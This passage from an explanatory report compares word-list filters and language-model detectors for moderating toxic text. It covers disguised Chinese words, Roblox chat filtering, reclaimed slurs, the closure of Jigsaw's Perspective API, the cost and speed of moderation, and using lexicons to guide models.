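Gemini 3.1 Pro was barely affected, so some language models can handle these disguises, and an operator's results will depend heavily on which model they choose. Symbols from other scripts were the more effective disguise against most models, probably because those symbols rarely appeared as parts of Chinese words in the training data.

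Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that the text might be disguised. Across the 12 models, the warning preserved on average only about one more correct answer per hundred. It helped GPT-5.5 more when the disguise used foreign symbols, raising the share of answers that stayed correct from 67% to 77%. Showing the text as an image also helped with foreign symbols but made split characters harder to interpret.

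These percentages exclude texts that a model had already misjudged in their original form. Before any alteration, the models matched the reference labels on only about 65% of the same 157 texts. A model whose judgments rarely change when words are disguised can therefore still disagree with the reference labels on about a third of the texts. Some of those disagreements reflect uncertain labels, since the two people who independently labelled every text agreed only modestly before they settled their differences.

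### Evidence from English

There are fewer tests of this kind on recent models in English. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied a filter in live use instead. They recorded 336 hours of public chat in four Roblox games during 2024 and 2025 and used text recognition to extract about two million messages from 105,214 players. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash signs, so the recordings show where the filter blocked text and what it let through. The filter blocked some or all of about 88,000 messages, or 4%.

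Roblox usually masked common swear words but left altered spellings and abbreviations of them visible. These variants made up most of the profanity the researchers found. The filter also appeared to use context, because it sometimes masked a whole phrase instead of a single word. The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 players whose messages the filter had blocked before. Many of these players reworded their messages and tried again, much as commenters did on the Portuguese sports forum.

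The study can't show what share of toxic messages the filter missed, because nobody outside Roblox can see the words behind the hash signs. Some apparent misspellings may be errors in the text recognition, which recovered 92% of messages and got a few characters wrong in those.

To find unsafe messages in such a large collection, Kaushik and colleagues tried four language models on 2,000 blocks of 50 messages that people had already labelled. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. Such a model could help moderators choose what to read, but it would make too many mistakes to block messages automatically. The task was broader than detecting profanity because it included grooming and requests for personal information, much of which depends on how a conversation develops.

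Language models also have difficulty with words whose meaning depends on the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose*, published in November 2026, tests four moderation models and four general-purpose language models on 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs that some people have reclaimed. None of the eight reliably matched the judgments of members of the affected communities about which uses were reclaimed, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. So replacing a word list with a language model doesn't by itself stop a filter from wrongly blocking in-group speech.

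These English results come from models that are now old. Despite its date, *Policy Over Purpose* uses GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which all came out in 2024. Models differed widely in the Chinese tests, so the best models of late 2026 may not make the same mistakes.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective, which appears in many of these experiments, will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and is not helping existing users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

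In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe what Perspective's users are losing. The service was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it for readers' comments. Jigsaw also retrained it from time to time, which Hartmann and colleagues consider justified because slurs and coded language change. Websites that used Perspective therefore received updates for new vocabulary without maintaining anything themselves.

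Jigsaw published no log of these changes and announced them only in a group that, by its own account, could not cover every update. When one team rescored a large set of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two tests of Perspective from different years may therefore have measured quite different models, and nobody will be able to repeat them after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study its past behaviour.

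Smaller sites now have to choose a replacement. On Discourse's support forum, one member asked whether to switch to a general language model, and another said they should, using Discourse's AI and automation features. A third had already tried Gemini Flash 2.0, found it inadequate for their community, and was advised to try a newer version.

### Cost and speed

Word lists remain in use alongside better detectors partly because they cost almost nothing to run. A filter can look up every word in a message in far less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary server, without sending users' messages to another company. Speed matters most in live chat, such as on Roblox, which checks each message before other players see it.

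Perspective's traffic peaked at 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second. If each request takes a tenth of a second, about 580 are in progress at any moment. If a language model took two seconds per request, about 11,600 would be in progress, and the operator would need enough hardware to process them all at once.

If a language model cost a hundredth of a cent per message, a platform with 500 million messages a day would pay $50,000 a day, while a forum with 10,000 would pay one dollar. Cost is therefore a strong reason to use lists on the largest platforms but a weak one on a small forum, where a moderator's time is worth far more than the model's fee.

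Searching the web adds further delay and expense. Cui and colleagues say their small model is efficient enough for online moderation, but they report no response times, and the model writes an explanation for every decision. An operator could reduce both the delay and the expense by storing what each search finds, so that a second message containing "Android" needs no new search. The stored results would be, in effect, a word list compiled by the model, with a description of each word's meanings. Like any list, it would need occasional checks, because a word can lose its abusive meaning or gain a different one.

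### Word lists as a first step or a reference

Some systems use a word list to decide which messages a model should read. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, first searches comments for terms from a slang glossary. A small language model, Gemma 4, then judges whether the writer used the matched term in its slang sense. The researchers searched first to reduce computation. They checked the model's answers against the glossary because language models sometimes report words that are not in the comment.

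This approach suits a study of known slang, but in moderation it would bring back the list's main weakness, because the model would never process a message whose only abusive word is unlisted. If 5% of messages contain a listed word, the large platform's bill in the example above falls from $50,000 to $2,500 a day, but the other 95% of messages go unchecked by the model. A longer list would raise recall with less harm to precision than in an ordinary filter, since the model can reject false matches, but each additional match would take more computing time.

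A list can also give a model information about words it might not recognise. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite toxic sentences politely in 15 languages. In one version of the prompt, they named any words in the sentence that were on a list of toxic expressions. The lists ranged from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian.

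Listing the toxic words in the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's overall score from 0.33 to 0.41. This score combines how polite the rewritten sentence is, how well it keeps the original meaning and how closely its wording matches a human rewrite. The improvement came entirely from meaning and wording, while the politeness score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The model may have removed the listed words but left in toxic language that the list missed. The prompt with the list also told the model to preserve the meaning and style, which the other prompt did not.

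The older GPT-3.5-turbo gained much more from the list. Its overall score rose from 0.15 to 0.32, and its politeness score from 0.59 to 0.75. Similarly, in the Chinese test, web search helped mainly with terms that the small model had not already learned. A list given to a current model will probably help most with terms the model could not have learned elsewhere, such as last month's slang or the private vocabulary of one forum.
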